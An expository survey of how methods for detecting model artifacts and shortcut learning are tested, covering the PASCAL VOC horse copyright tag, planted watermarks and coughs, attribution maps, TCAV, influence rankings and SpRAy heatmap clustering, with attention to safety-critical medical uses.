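# Testing methods that find model artifacts: planted artifacts in toy setups and real artifacts in safety-critical systems

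## What a model artifact is and how a method for finding one is tested

A classifier learns from labelled examples to use whatever helps it predict the label, including features that have no bearing on the task. A watermark, the colour cast of one hospital's images or the length of a text may happen to correlate with a label. Such a feature is an artifact, and what a model learns from it, such as a reliance on the watermark or an internal unit that responds to it, is a model artifact. Researchers also use the terms shortcut learning, spurious correlations and the Clever Hans effect, the last named after a horse that around 1900 appeared to do sums but was responding to other signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using these different names mostly cite only their own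 members.

A detection method takes a model, and usually data, and reports suspected model artifacts. Researchers tend to test a method first in a setup where they planted the artifact themselves, because they can then score the method against the ground truth, the known correct answer. They don't have the ground truth for the models that people actually want to examine.

### The horse tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that served for years as a benchmark for recognising twenty kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag near the bottom edge. The tag is a natural artifact, because nobody put it there to mislead a classifier. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the challenge overlooked it for many years, until heatmaps of one classifier's decisions revealed it. Lapuschkin,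 Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined that classifier in detail in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

Three claims about the tag are easily confused. One is that the tag is in the data and tends to appear with horses. Counting is enough to check this, without any model, but it can't show whether the tag is irrelevant to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as an input feature that encodes the label but has no meaningful connection to the process behind the task's data, and leaves it to people who know the domain to judge whether a feature has such a connection. For example, it takes someone familiar with X-rays to say that a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand has no bearing on the patient's age.

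The claim of response is that something measurable in the model changes when the tag is present. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed attribution maps, heatmaps that score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and for the horse pictures the highest scores fell on the corner with the tag. The claim of dependence is that the model's decision depends on the tag. To show this, they cut the tag out of a horse picture, after which the classifier no longer detected a horse, and pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, where the classifier then detected one.

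One of the three claims can be true when another is false. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a deep neural network on the same benchmark and found that cutting out the tag left its output almost unchanged, so the artifact was present but this model did not depend on it. A model can also respond to an artifact without depending on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and computed attribution maps by five methods. The watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance whether the watermark had appeared mostly on dogs in training, equally often on both animals, or never. A bright patch on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of dependence without a test of whether editing the input changes the decision.

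Adebayo and colleagues measure how strongly a model depends on a signal with what they call the spurious score. They take inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it, then add the signal. The score is the share of these inputs that the model switches to that class. They treat the model as reliant if the score is above 0.85 for any planted signal, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

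### Why test accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually set aside part of a dataset, often a fifth, and score the trained model on it. Both parts come from the same collection, so a tag that helps on the training pictures also helps on the test pictures, and the score can reveal little about whether the model relies on the tag. The two PASCAL models were compared on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right pictures ahead of the others. Across all twenty classes, the neural network scored 72.12 and the tag-reliant classifier 59.99. On horses, the network scored 81.60 and the classifier 80.45, a difference that Lapuschkin and colleagues do not find statistically significant. The classifier did about as well on horses presumably because the tag, and the hurdles that appear in many of the other horse pictures, made up for what it had not learned about horses.

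When training and test data share an artifact, it can reverse the ranking of two models. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, one set of training pictures had the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and another had it on half of each. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On test pictures with the lopsided watermark, the model trained on lopsided pictures scored 0.92 and the model trained on balanced ones scored 0.89, so a developer who went by test score would pick the model with the artifact. On test pictures with the watermark spread evenly, the first model's score fell to 0.79 and the second's stayed at 0.89.

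The artifact-reliant model had an AUC of 0.86 on test pictures without the watermark, higher than its 0.79 on the balanced set, where half the cats and half the dogs carry it. This is probably because AUC depends only on how the pictures are ranked. When no picture has the watermark, every score shifts towards "cat" by the same amount, so the ranking changes little. In the balanced set, the shift differs between pictures with and without the watermark, which disrupts the ranking.

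*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which deals with fake news and sarcasm detection, makes the general point about single-dataset splits and recommends also testing on at least one other collection and running a test that controls for text length, the artifact in that case. Delzer and Bender add that the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, often contain the same correlation, so the choice can favour a version that relies on the artifact. Controlling for length works well when someone already suspects length, but a detection method has to be useful when nobody yet suspects a particular artifact.

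### Four grades of test

A test can measure more when the experimenters know more about the model's faults. The clearest definitions come from work on blindspots, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property and on which a model does much worse than on other inputs. For a model that relies on the tag, horses without tags may well be a blindspot. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) consider methods that return a list of suspected groups of images, and score the list as follows.

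- A reported group belongs to a true blindspot if at least a set share of the group's images, 80% in their tests on generated images, lie inside that blindspot.
- The list covers a true blindspot if the groups that belong to it jointly contain at least a set share of its images, again 80%.
- The discovery rate is the number of covered blindspots divided by the number of true blindspots.
- The false discovery rate is the number of reported groups that belong to no true blindspot, divided by the number of reported groups.

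Suppose a model fails on zebras, and the test data contain 200 zebra pictures. A method returns one group of 90 pictures of zebras with people and another of 80 pictures of zebras without people. Neither group covers the blindspot alone, but together they include 170 of the 200 pictures, or 85%, so the method counts as having found it.

Computing the AUC requires a different kind of answer key, one that labels each case as positive or negative, for instance by whether a picture carries a tag or a model contains a planted fault. The AUC measures how well the method's scores separate the positive cases from the negative ones.

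| Test | What the experimenters know | Discovery rate | False discovery rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated data, planted artifact | Every feature of every input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real data, planted artifact | What they planted | For planted artifacts only | No, only an upper bound | For the planted artifact |
| Real data, documented natural artifact | One or a few natural artifacts | For documented artifacts only | No, only an upper bound | If someone has marked the inputs that carry it |
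| Real data, nothing known | Nothing in advance | No | Not from a list; only by checking each report | No |

The usual toy setup uses generated data. Plumb and colleagues generated images of simple shapes, mislabeled every training image in chosen groups, such as those with both a square and a circle, and trained models to detect squares. Because they knew every feature that could vary between images, they could confirm that each model was about 99% accurate outside the chosen groups and close to 0% accurate inside them, which ruled out other blindspots.

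A semi-controlled test plants the artifact in real data, so the experimenters' list of the model's faults is no longer complete. Suppose a method returns ten groups from a model trained on photographs, and three of them match what the experimenters planted. The other seven may be false alarms, or they may be real faults that the model picked up from the photographs. The false discovery rate could be anything from 0 to 0.7. Nobody can check every describable group of photographs, so Plumb and colleagues report only a discovery rate for their photographic tests. A narrower kind of false alarm can still be measured. Adebayo and colleagues also train models that demonstrably do not rely on the planted signal, and check whether an explanation method points to the signal anyway.

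Testing on a documented natural artifact, such as the horse tag, avoids the worry that planted artifacts are unusually easy to find. But the known cases probably lean towards artifacts that existing methods find easily, because artifacts get documented when somebody finds them, often with an earlier detection method. With a single known artifact, the test also gives only a yes or no instead of a discovery rate.

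When no artifacts are known beforehand, experimenters can only check each report individually. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice medical questions that come with images, grades suspected shortcuts by the strength of the evidence. The lowest grade is for candidates flagged by a rule or an automatic judge. The second requires that a model can still answer the question when part of the input, such as the image, is withheld. The third requires that removing or neutralising the cue changes the model's behaviour, which is evidence that the model depends on it. For the highest grade, experts must judge that the edited question is still medically valid and that the edit has weakened the shortcut. Plumb and colleagues propose a similar check for blindspots, in which a person describes the suspected group, such as "zebras outside", and the experimenters test the model on new pictures of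 that kind. Such checks give the share of reports that hold up, but not a discovery rate, because the number of artifacts the method missed remains unknown.

### Planting coughs, and checking that the model learned them

A model does not always learn an artifact planted in its training data. If it does not, a method that reports nothing is right, but the scoring will count that as a miss. Experimenters therefore need an uptake check, a measurement showing that the model learned the planted artifact. In the photographic tests by Plumb and colleagues, only 65 of 90 models learned all their intended blindspots. The team sensibly excluded the other 25, but this left a larger share of broad blindspots ("zebras"), because models learned narrow ones ("elephants with people") less often as the number planted in one model went up.

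In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used recordings of emotional speech from the IEMOCAP dataset. They added a cough, drawn from a set of 40, at a random moment in every utterance labelled "happy" and left the angry, sad and neutral utterances unchanged. They trained a model on four recording sessions and tested it on a fifth. The AUC for "happy" was 0.761 with the original recordings and 0.943 with the coughs.

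The chance that the model ranked a random happy utterance above a random other one rose from about 75% to about 95%. The speech had not changed, and the coughs were the only new clue to the label, so the rise is good evidence that the model learned to use them. A model that detected the coughs perfectly and relied only on them would have reached 100%, so this one either learned them incompletely or still used other cues.

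The rise does not show how far any single decision depends on the cough. A model that ignores the voice and a model that combines the cough with cues in the voice could both score 0.943. Adding coughs to angry, sad and neutral utterances and counting the switches to "happy", much as the spurious score does, would help distinguish them. So would removing the coughs from the happy utterances and measuring how far the score falls from 0.943. Bolaños and colleagues report neither test. They also do not report the original model's score on recordings with coughs, which would show how much of the rise required learning from coughs.

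Their paper also reports an AUC of 0.92 for the detection method, whereas the 0.943 is for the emotion classifier. The method silences short stretches of a recording, observes how the model's output shifts, and assigns an importance to each tenth of a second. The 0.92 measures how well, on average, those importances separate the tenths with a cough from the tenths without. In the one example that they plot for both models, the model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, though it focused mainly on the word "great". That model had no planted artifact to learn, so a reader who saw only its importance curve would be right that it responded to the cough but could easily mistake that response for a learned artifact.

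### What makes a setting safety-critical

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* gives the standard engineering definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment, such as a medical device or aircraft flight controls. The law makes a similar distinction. The European Union's 2026 amendment of the AI Act narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system counts as high-risk, to systems that could harm people's health and safety or property. For model artifacts, a setting is safety-critical if an undetected artifact can injure someone or disable a safeguard. The definition includes safeguards because their failure may cause harm only indirectly. For example, if a filter for dangerous requests lets through any request containing a certain phrase, the harm comes from the requests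 that pass.

Delzer and Bender describe a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there. Such a model may miss sick patients at a hospital where that correlation doesn't hold, and the staff have no reason to look for the fault because the model scored well in testing.

If the detection method misses an artifact, that model stays in use. A false alarm at first only takes up an expert's time, and the two errors can differ enormously in seriousness. If leaving an artifact in place is a thousand times worse than spending time on a check, then a report is worth checking whenever it has more than one chance in a thousand of being right (assuming that the check settles the matter and the developers can then repair the model). This favors sensitive methods that flag a great deal.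 But experts can check only so many reports, and a mistaken one may lead developers to remove a medically sound cue. *MedQA-MM* treats its automatic detections only as candidates, because the same cue can be clinically valid in one question and a shortcut in another. Plumb and colleagues also note that fixing a single blindspot often makes a model worse on others. On a real model with no answer key, developers can count the false alarms by checking the reports, but they can't count the misses, which in these settings are usually the more serious error.

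## Heatmaps and other explanations when the artifact is not known in advance

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to images and count how many predictions change. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a more elaborate check for classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. An image generator redraws each X-ray as if it had been taken from the other direction. The experimenters trained classifiers on data with ten different levels of correlation between direction and diagnosis. The pairs of original and redrawn X-rays revealed that classifiers relied on direction, which did not show up in their accuracy.

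Both checks confirm an artifact that somebody already suspects. Discovering an unknown one is harder, because nobody knows which edit to try. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that developers can't realistically anticipate every artifact in a dataset. Developers therefore use explanation methods to find out what mattered to the model, and a person checks the results for anything that shouldn't have. This is how people found the horse tag. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether the approach works more generally by planting artifacts and not telling users about them.

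### Three kinds of explanation

They tested four ways of computing an attribution map. The plain gradient measures, for each pixel, how much the score for a class would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop works backwards through the network like the plain gradient but keeps only the positive contributions at each step.

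A concept activation vector measures a model's sensitivity to a feature that the user names. The user collects images with the feature, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and images without it, and runs both sets through the model. In any one layer, each image produces a list of activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A linear classifier finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of points, and the vector v is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the images with the feature. If h is an image's activations and f(h) is the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, the sensitivity is ∇f(h)·v, the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along v. TCAV, the method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, gives the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. It can test for a hospital tag only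 if someone has thought to collect tagged images.

The remaining kind of explanation ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how much the model's error on a test image would change if a given training example had counted slightly more in training. The influence is −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train), where L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Working with H takes a lot of computation for a large network, so Adebayo and colleagues computed the ranking on a simpler model they had trained to imitate the network. If the top-ranked examples all carry a hospital tag, a user may guess that the tag matters.

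### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The experiment covered three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task, Adebayo and colleagues planted a signal in the images of one class. The signal was a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the pre-puberty images.

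Adebayo and colleagues trained five models per condition from different random starting points and used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on the signal and which were clean. They acknowledge that the clean models could still have relied on something else in the data.

For attribution maps, the measures use an index of how alike two pictures look. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

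- **Known signal.** They compared the reliant model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** They compared the two models' maps of an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user who has only such images will see nothing unusual about the reliant model.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two models' maps of an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the clean model then looks as if it relied on the signal too. In a variant, they compared the clean model's map with the ideal map.

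The averages for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: reliant model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: clean model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: both models, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: both models, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
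| Blur: reliant model and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: both models, unblurred images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: both models, blurred images | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model did not. On the dog pictures, the clean models' gradient maps were more similar to the ideal map (0.76) than the reliant models' maps (0.71). A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude much about the model. With the blur, the maps failed even for a known signal, and their similarity to the ideal map never exceeded 0.35 in any of the three tasks.

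The values for an unknown signal are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a tag to someone who has only untagged images. But 0.37 is weak similarity by their own scale, so the two models' maps looked quite different. Maps from two clean models with different random starting points might differ just as much, but the published tables don't include that comparison. Even a real difference would help a user only if it pointed to the tag.

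Adding the tag to the image made the reliant and clean models' maps more alike for three of the four methods on hand X-rays, and for all four on knees and dogs. For the plain gradient on hands, similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.51. The two models differ in how they treat the tag, so a good detection method should have made their maps less alike. The maps seem to depend largely on whether the tag is visible in the image.

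TCAV gave fewer false alarms and could indicate reliance on the tag or the stripes when the user tested for them, but it did poorly on the blur. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores for anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between reliant and clean models for any signal. This is the expected result for a method that examines only the concepts it is given, although the test could have missed a real difference. The researchers also examined a variant that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

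Influence rankings worked if the user already knew which test image to choose. When the model relied on the signal, the top-ranked training examples for a test image with the signal included more images that also had it. The share of top-ranked examples from the correct class also rose, so a user who checked only whether the examples came from the right class would have trusted the defective model more.

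### What users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
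|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the unwarned participants to reject the reliant model, and among the warned participants only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the methods fail to help people discover artifacts. However, unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the reliant model a point below the clean one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations apparently made people somewhat warier, but a middling rating of 3 would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital. The participants were also judging dog pictures. A radiologist looking at X-rays might notice more, or might be so used to hospital tags that they ignore them.

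### Random labels and altered birds

The ideal map that Adebayo and colleagues used as their answer key marks only the tag, but a model that relies heavily on the tag may still use the bones when both are present. A map that shows both would then be correct but still lose points. Zhou and colleagues had already avoided this problem by making everything except the artifact useless for predicting the label.

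They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so that the species no longer indicated the label. Then they altered every image whose new label was positive by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding pixel noise, or adding a watermark. A model that ignores the alteration can expect 50% accuracy on these labels. If each label is instead kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, such a model can expect at most max(r, 1 − r). Of the 100 models they trained with coin-flip labels, 70% scored above 95% on test images. With 200 test images per pair of species, the chance of guessing that well is far below one in a trillion, so a score this high is enough to show that a model learned to use the alteration.

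Nearly all of the importance in an attribution map should then fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods that Zhou and colleagues tested achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates each part's contribution by considering many combinations of the other parts, did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of the importance inside it on average, compared with 40% for a map that spread importance at random. As the models came to depend more on the alteration during training, only SHAP's maps for the watermark consistently reflected the change.

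The maps were also poor at showing when a model relied on a missing watermark. Only the positive images had a watermark, so a model could recognise a negative image by the lack of one, but the maps often gave the watermark's region less importance when it was empty than when it held a watermark. A person examining a negative prediction could easily be misled about the reason for it.

These results only partly support the idea that hard-to-see artifacts are the main problem. SHAP did better on larger watermarks than on smaller ones, which is a drawback because people most need help with artifacts they would otherwise overlook. For the other methods and alterations, visibility had no consistent effect. The type of alteration also mattered, so Adebayo and colleagues' poor results with blur may be due to the nature of blur as well as to how hard it is to see.

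The problem also occurs with text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, and trained models that reached over 97% accuracy. Those models used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight, and some researchers read the weights as measures of importance. The articles were the only words that could predict the label, but they made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining a real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their planned method finds it. Developers can run the same check with a trojan, a planted behaviour that a specific trigger sets off.

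### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and can't be used to compare different kinds of explanation. An image-similarity index and a statistical test on concept scores have no common unit. It is also unclear what value a worthless explanation would get, unless someone computes that baseline separately for each kind.

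Their alternative replaces the user with a classifier. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type to predict from a single explanation whether a model was reliant or clean. They tested it on explanations from the other 60 models, computed on new images. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance level.

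The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from reliant models and half from clean ones, the lowest average loss any classifier can reach is 1 − JS bits. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of explanations have the same distribution, so the classifier can only guess, and 1 when they never overlap. The trained classifiers were seldom accurate enough for their loss to estimate the divergence, so the score uses accuracy instead.

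Cardozo and colleagues applied the score to models that classify generated images of simple shapes. The planted artifacts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. Attribution maps and influential training examples scored best. A method that extracts concepts from the model's activations scored lower and worked well only on images that contained the artifact. Scores fell sharply when the artifact was noise, which is consistent with the earlier difficulties with blur.

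The highest scores came from images that belonged to the artifact's class but lacked the artifact, plausibly because a model that has learned to detect a stripe gives importance to the place where the stripe should be. Explanations of artifact-free images can therefore contain much information about an artifact. This changes the interpretation of the 2022 results, because users may fail to discover an artifact when the explanations contain signs of it that they can't recognise.

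However, the classifier learned from labelled explanations of models with and without the exact artifact it was tested on, and a user looking for an unknown artifact has no such labels. Its accuracy shows that the explanations contain information about the artifact, but not that anyone could extract it without those labels. Training the classifier on stripes and testing it on tags would be a fairer test of whether it can detect an unknown artifact. Repeating the experiment on photographs or X-rays would also help, because natural variation between these images could hide differences that stand out among simple shapes.

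### Why clean models set off false alarms

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) reported that some attribution methods are more likely than others to mark features that matter little to the model. In 2026, Clark and colleagues measured the cause with their watermarked images of cats and dogs. Whether a test image carried the watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark's area, while the watermark's role in training accounted for at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that bright areas had small numerical values, the methods gave the watermark substantially less importance.

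One of the methods was the technique that had highlighted the horse tag, with the same settings. An edge detector might well have highlighted that tag too. The heatmap can still be useful for discovery because it prompts a person to look at the corner of the picture, but it would have done so even if the model had ignored the tag.

The 3% figure may understate what the maps can show about a model that depends heavily on an artifact, because the watermark in this experiment only imperfectly predicted the animal. Adebayo and colleagues' models depended much more strongly on their artifacts, and the maps separated reliant from clean models somewhat better, at least on the hand X-rays. The gap was still too small for a user to judge a model from a single map.

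Using an uninformative feature can also be legitimate. Clark and colleagues give the example of a watermark that overlaps the animal. A well-trained model may use the watermark to infer what it covers, which improves predictions even if the watermark appears equally often on cats and dogs. An accurate heatmap would then mark the watermark although the model has no fault.

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner et al., 2025) tested the related assumption that a healthy classifier relies mainly on the object and a faulty one on the background. The study used six sets of rendered German traffic-sign images, each with 90,200 images covering 82 types of sign. In three sets, each sign appeared in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning of children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings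 were random. Within each group of three, the sets differed in how far the camera angle varied. The image generator came from *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher et al., 2025), which had compared the generated images with a benchmark of real traffic signs. Cross-tests suggested a fairly narrow gap between the synthetic and real images.

This design can switch the correlation with the background on and off while everything else stays the same, which is nearly impossible with real photographs. It also allows for legitimate reasons for a network to use pixels outside the sign. A network may need the edge of a sign to recognise its shape, and a tilted camera may make that edge more important. Sielemann and colleagues tested networks of three architectures and conclude that background importance can reflect complex properties of the data and the task, not only how well the network has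 learned. High background importance is therefore an ambiguous warning even when the attribution map is accurate. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by placing shapes on crowded backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so any importance assigned to the background is an error. This makes the score easy to interpret, but it leaves out cases like traffic signs, where the background may be a legitimate clue.

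### Partial reliance and automated search

The 2022 experiments compared models that relied heavily on a signal with models that hardly relied on it. Real models presumably often fall in between, and newer tests plant artifacts at several strengths. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) presents a ten-class dataset of clothing pasted onto photographs, in which a coloured patch, a type of background or a colour tint matches the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time.

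*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in different shares of the training images, from none to all. As models come to rely on the block, their accuracy on clean images falls, and explanations should give less importance to real concepts. The paper's new method tracked this decline reliably on both datasets, while three variants of a method that predicts through named concepts did not. However, the reported correlations rest on only four planting rates, and the test comes from the new method's developers.

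None of these tests requires a person to discover an unknown artifact from explanations alone. Some researchers have tried to make the search less dependent on the person. Delzer and Bender describe clustering the heatmaps of many images so that a user can review a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. Another approach is to have an AI agent do the search. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tests such an agent on 130 object-recognition models built with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as on an object's colour, its background or the demographic traits of people in the picture. The researchers can set the strength of each reliance, and they included deliberately unnatural ones, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. Without unnatural cases, an agent could score well just by guessing the biases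 that researchers already know about.

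## Clustering heatmaps, from coloured squares to medical microscope images

A heatmap can reveal a model artifact only if the picture contains the artifact. A fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures carry the copyright tag, so someone who looked at three horse pictures would miss it about half the time. If an artifact were in 1% of the pictures, a person would need to look at about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, reduces this work by clustering the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who introduced it in their 2019 paper on the horse tag, call it semi-automated because a person still has to interpret the clusters.

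### How SpRAy sorts red and white zeros

Delzer and Bender illustrate the method with MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They coloured half the zeros red and left all the other digits white. A model trained on these pictures can recognise a red zero by its colour but has to recognise a white one by its shape. SpRAy should separate these two kinds of decision without labels showing which zeros are red.

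It starts by computing a heatmap for every zero, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that highlighted the horse tag. This technique takes the model's score for the class, f(x), and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has relevance 6 and received 2 units of input from one neuron and 1 unit from another, those two get relevances of 4 and 2. In general, neuron i gets

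R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to f(x).

SpRAy then compares the heatmaps. The similarity of heatmaps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones, with σ setting how quickly it falls. In a common variant, SpRAy keeps this weight only for each heatmap's nearest neighbours and sets the others to 0. The result is a graph in which every heatmap has links to the few that resemble it most.

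The next step turns the graph into coordinates. Let S be the matrix of weights and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The graph Laplacian is

L = I − D⁻¹S

If a vector v holds one number for each heatmap, multiplying v by D⁻¹S replaces each number with the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, so Lv is the difference between each number and that average. An eigenvector of L with an eigenvalue near 0 therefore gives nearly the same number to strongly linked heatmaps. If the red zeros formed one connected group and the white zeros another, with no links between them, L would have two eigenvalues of exactly 0. Their eigenvectors could give one number to every red zero and a different number to every white one.

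SpRAy takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each heatmap's k entries in them as its coordinates. A standard clustering algorithm can then divide the points into groups, and a program such as t-SNE can plot them in two dimensions. Delzer and Bender's plot of the zeros shows two distinct clusters, one for each colour. A person looks at some pictures from each cluster, notices that one cluster contains only red zeros, and decides whether colour is a legitimate reason for classifying an image as a zero.

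Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment raises the worry that red zeros might form a cluster just because they are red, whether or not the model uses the colour. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence against this in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They trained ten models, each on a version of MNIST in which about a fifth of one digit's pictures had a distinctive colour. To check whether each model had learned to use the colour, they coloured every picture in the validation set and examined how often the model mistook other digits for the one coloured in training.

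The models with coloured twos and fours had barely learned the colour, and their heatmaps did not form clear clusters, although the colour was just as visible. For the models with coloured zeros, threes, sixes, sevens and nines, accuracy on the coloured pictures fell below 30%, and the clusters separated well. The ones and eights were exceptions. The heatmaps for the ones formed clear clusters, although that model still classified more than half of the coloured pictures correctly. The model with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, but this did not show in its heatmaps. SpRAy's clusters therefore mostly reflected what the models had learned, but the method missed at least one artifact even in this simple setup.

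### Mannequins, watermarks and laptop lids

Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated SpRAy on the horse tag. They chose which classes to examine by looking at the eigenvalues. Several values near 0 followed by a jump suggest that the heatmaps form as many clusters as there are values near 0. Inspecting eigenvalues by eye was practical for the twenty classes of PASCAL VOC, but ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes in its standard version. Anders and colleagues therefore ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high when the clusters lie far apart compared with the spread inside them, and examined the clusters in the highest-scoring classes.

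This turned up several natural artifacts in a widely used dataset:

- Many pictures of garbage trucks carried the same watermark.
- A cluster of pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) showed them on mannequins, and the heatmaps marked the mannequins' heads.
- Pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre and another in Latin letters in the corner. The second also appeared in many other classes.
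- A set of mountain bike pictures had a distinctive grey border and a watermark.
- A large group of laptop pictures showed the same digitally rendered lid from the same angle, with different patterns printed on it.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues checked by hand for artifacts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, the score separated classes with and without artifacts well. In the other two sets, its AUC was close to chance. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of an artifact, but a low score does not guarantee that there is none. The random classes are arguably the fairest test because they cover the whole range of scores, and the ranking was of little use for them. However, they contained few artifacts, so their AUC is imprecise.

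Even within a suspicious class, the most distinct cluster may be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of 32 clusters contained good pictures of trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but shouldn't be used to identify them. A program that reported only the top cluster would have missed the third.

Such a cluster shows that the model responds to the artifact. To test how much the model depends on it, Anders and colleagues inserted artifacts into every validation picture. The cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy collapse, though it's debatable whether this pattern is an artifact, since it is often the only thing in the picture that defines the class. The Chinese characters from the carton pictures also lowered accuracy, and further training with the characters added to other classes reduced the damage. The garbage-truck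 watermark had surprisingly little effect, although the heatmaps marked it strongly, so a cluster can lead people to a real watermark on which the model hardly depends.

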